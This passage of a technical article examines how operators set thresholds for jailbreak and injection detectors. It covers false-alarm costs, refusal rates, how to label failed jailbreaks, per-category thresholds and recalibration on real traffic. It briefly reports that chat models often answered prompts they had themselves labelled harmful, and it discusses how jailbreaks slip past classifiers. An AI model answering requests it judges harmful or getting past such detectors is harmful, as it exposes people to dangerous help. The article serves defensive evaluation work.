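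Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on these exam questions at the same robustness, so the problem is partly small classifiers' limited ability in chemistry. This is a drawback of first checks that use little compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, at thresholds that gave the same refusal rate on WildChat. In their final system, the larger classifier can clear many of these requests.

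Security researchers probably face a similar burden with injection detectors, as the false alarms on GitHub suggest. For other groups, the argument is mostly by analogy. Clinicians ask about overdoses, novelists write about poisonings, and some people write in dialects that are rare in training data. All of these can differ from a detector's usual inputs, but developers seldom publish false-alarm rates for these groups. The role-play prompts missing from JailbreaksOverTime would have been useful for testing false alarms on fiction writers' prompts.

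False alarms also harm some people more than others. A casual user can rephrase the question or give up, but a doctor with an urgent question about a poisoned patient may lose time the patient needs. Rephrasing helps less when the detector reacts to the subject itself, because it keeps blocking the same person. An operator could use a higher threshold for users whose profession it has verified, since false alarms harm them more and their prompts are less likely to be attacks.

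### What a missed attack costs when the model may still refuse

If the language model refuses a share r of the attacks that the detector misses, and each successful attack does harm H, then the cost of a miss is

c_FN = (1 − r) · H.

Suppose H equals 99 false alarms. The threshold is then 0.01 if the model never refuses, and about 0.09 if it refuses 90 percent of the attacks that the detector misses. But a model may refuse most plain requests and still comply with disguised ones. In the automated test by Sharma and colleagues, Claude alone stopped 14 percent of jailbreaks, which would raise the threshold only from 0.010 to 0.012. An operator should therefore measure r on the attacks that its detector misses, not on harmful requests in general.

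*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an article by researchers at the AI safety centre CeSIA, gives another reason not to rely on the model's refusals. In tests from early 2025, chat models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response conflicted with its own label on about 30 percent of prompts, and Mistral Large's did on more than half. These rates also include refusals of prompts that the model had labelled benign, so they overstate how often the models answered prompts they considered harmful.

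The researchers argue that in safety-critical uses, a missed attack is much worse than an occasional false alarm. Their scoring system is consistent with this when attacks are rare, even though it gives detection and false alarms equal weight, because it combines rates rather than numbers of prompts. If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, one percentage point of missed attacks is 10 prompts and one point of false alarms is 9,990, so a missed attack counts as much as 999 false alarms. The score leaves out benign prompts in jailbreak templates, although the researchers found that some detectors flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it came in one.

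The harm from a single missed attack depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Each step has a 95 percent chance of success with a fully detailed answer and a 50 percent chance with a half-detailed one. With full detail on every step, the attacker has a 7.7 percent chance of completing the project. With full detail on 60 percent of the steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step is 77 percent, and the chance of completing the project falls to about 0.0002 percent. One missed attack would then do little harm by itself. This calculation assumes that success on one step doesn't affect the next, but that assumption fails for a jailbreak that works on every question. Missing such a jailbreak does far more harm, so Anthropic focused on this kind.

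### Whether a failed jailbreak counts as an attack

Developers disagree about how to label jailbreak attempts that fail, such as those the model refuses. Some label a prompt by what it asks for, while others count it as an attack only if the model gave a harmful answer.

Counting failed jailbreak attempts as benign rather than as attacks can greatly change a detector's measured error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and a detector flags 95 of the successes and 805 of the 900 failures. If all the attempts count as attacks, the detector misses 10 percent and raises no false alarms. If the failures count as benign, it misses 5 percent and has a false-positive rate of 89 percent.

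0DIN calls it "unsound" to label failed jailbreak attempts as benign, because they still contain harmful content that a guardrail should flag. Its own test therefore left them out, counting only successful attacks as attacks and using separate harmless requests as the benign prompts. This keeps the labeling problem out of the error rates, but the rates don't cover the failed attempts that a detector would receive in real traffic.

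It is safer to label prompts by what they ask for than by whether the attempt succeeds. Labelling by outcome ties the detector to one model, since an attempt that fails today may succeed after an update or on a second try. It could also give nearly identical prompts opposite labels, and a curriculum that gives extra attention to hard examples would pick out many of these prompts. The argument for labelling by outcome is that blocking an attempt prevents no harm if the model would have refused anyway, but the cost formula already accounts for this through r.

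### A separate threshold for each category

Missed attacks and false alarms do more harm in some subjects than in others, so an operator may want different thresholds for weapons and for legal advice. Lin and colleagues give PGuard a separate threshold for each of 29 categories of harm and calibrate the thresholds on held-out data. Prompts and answers also have separate thresholds, as do text and images. The table shows some of the thresholds for text prompts, with the range across all 12 versions of PGuard.

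| Category | One 9-billion-parameter version | Range over 12 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous weapons | 0.74 | 0.46–0.89 |
| Malicious code | 0.68 | 0.13–0.75 |
| Unqualified medical advice | 0.54 | 0.35–0.72 |
| Unauthorised legal advice | 0.11 | 0.10–0.65 |

These thresholds probably compensate for scores that run high in some categories and low in others. They do not reflect how bad each kind of error is. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.74 for weapons would mean that a false alarm is almost three times as bad as a missed attack, while 0.11 for legal advice would mean that a missed attack is eight times as bad as a false alarm. The wide ranges across versions of PGuard are further evidence, since the harm from malicious code doesn't depend on which version checks the prompt. An operator who wants to set thresholds by the relative harm of the two errors would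 first have to turn each category's scores into probabilities.

With separate thresholds, false alarms can also add up, because PGuard flags a prompt if any category's score exceeds its threshold. If each of 29 categories wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of benign prompts, the total would be 2.9 percent. The version in the table flagged 0.4 percent of everyday instructions and 7.1 percent of WildChat prompts that Lin and colleagues treat as benign. Anthropic's classifiers flagged about 0.1 percent of WildChat, but they look only for help with a few kinds of weapon. An operator therefore needs a limit on total false alarms as well as a threshold for each category.

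### Recalibrating on real traffic

A threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit on one set of prompts may produce far more on another. NeuralTrust chose the threshold for its 2026 detector, *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, to flag at most 1 percent of benign prompts in the company's validation data. On five outside test sets with benign prompts, the detector flagged between 9.4 and 83.4 percent of them, including 33.9 percent of NotInject. Some of these sets are deliberately hard or may define attacks differently, but the gap is too large for an operator to trust the original limit. NeuralTrust advises recalibrating on representative traffic.

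A threshold set on WildChat can also produce fewer refusals in real traffic than intended. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, but the systems refused only 0.073 and 0.038 percent of Claude's traffic. Lower thresholds might therefore have caught more attacks while keeping refusals of Claude's traffic within the intended 0.1 percent.

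Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. Such a run measures how often a detector flags prompts, but people still have to read a sample of the flagged prompts to estimate how many are false alarms. The system flagged 0.05 percent of prompts, including any real attacks it caught, so false alarms made up at most 0.05 percent of traffic. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the system would have flagged at most half of the attacks, so either attacks are rarer than that in Claude's traffic or the system misses many of them.

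Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. An operator who finds no false alarms in 3,000 randomly chosen benign prompts can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, and measuring the rate for a small group of users takes a separate sample from that group. The operator has to repeat the measurement whenever it retrains the detector, because new examples, new weights or unequal penalties like Sangfor's can shift the scores. Ordinary traffic contains too few attacks to measure how many the detector misses, so the operator also needs a separate, regularly updated set of attacks.
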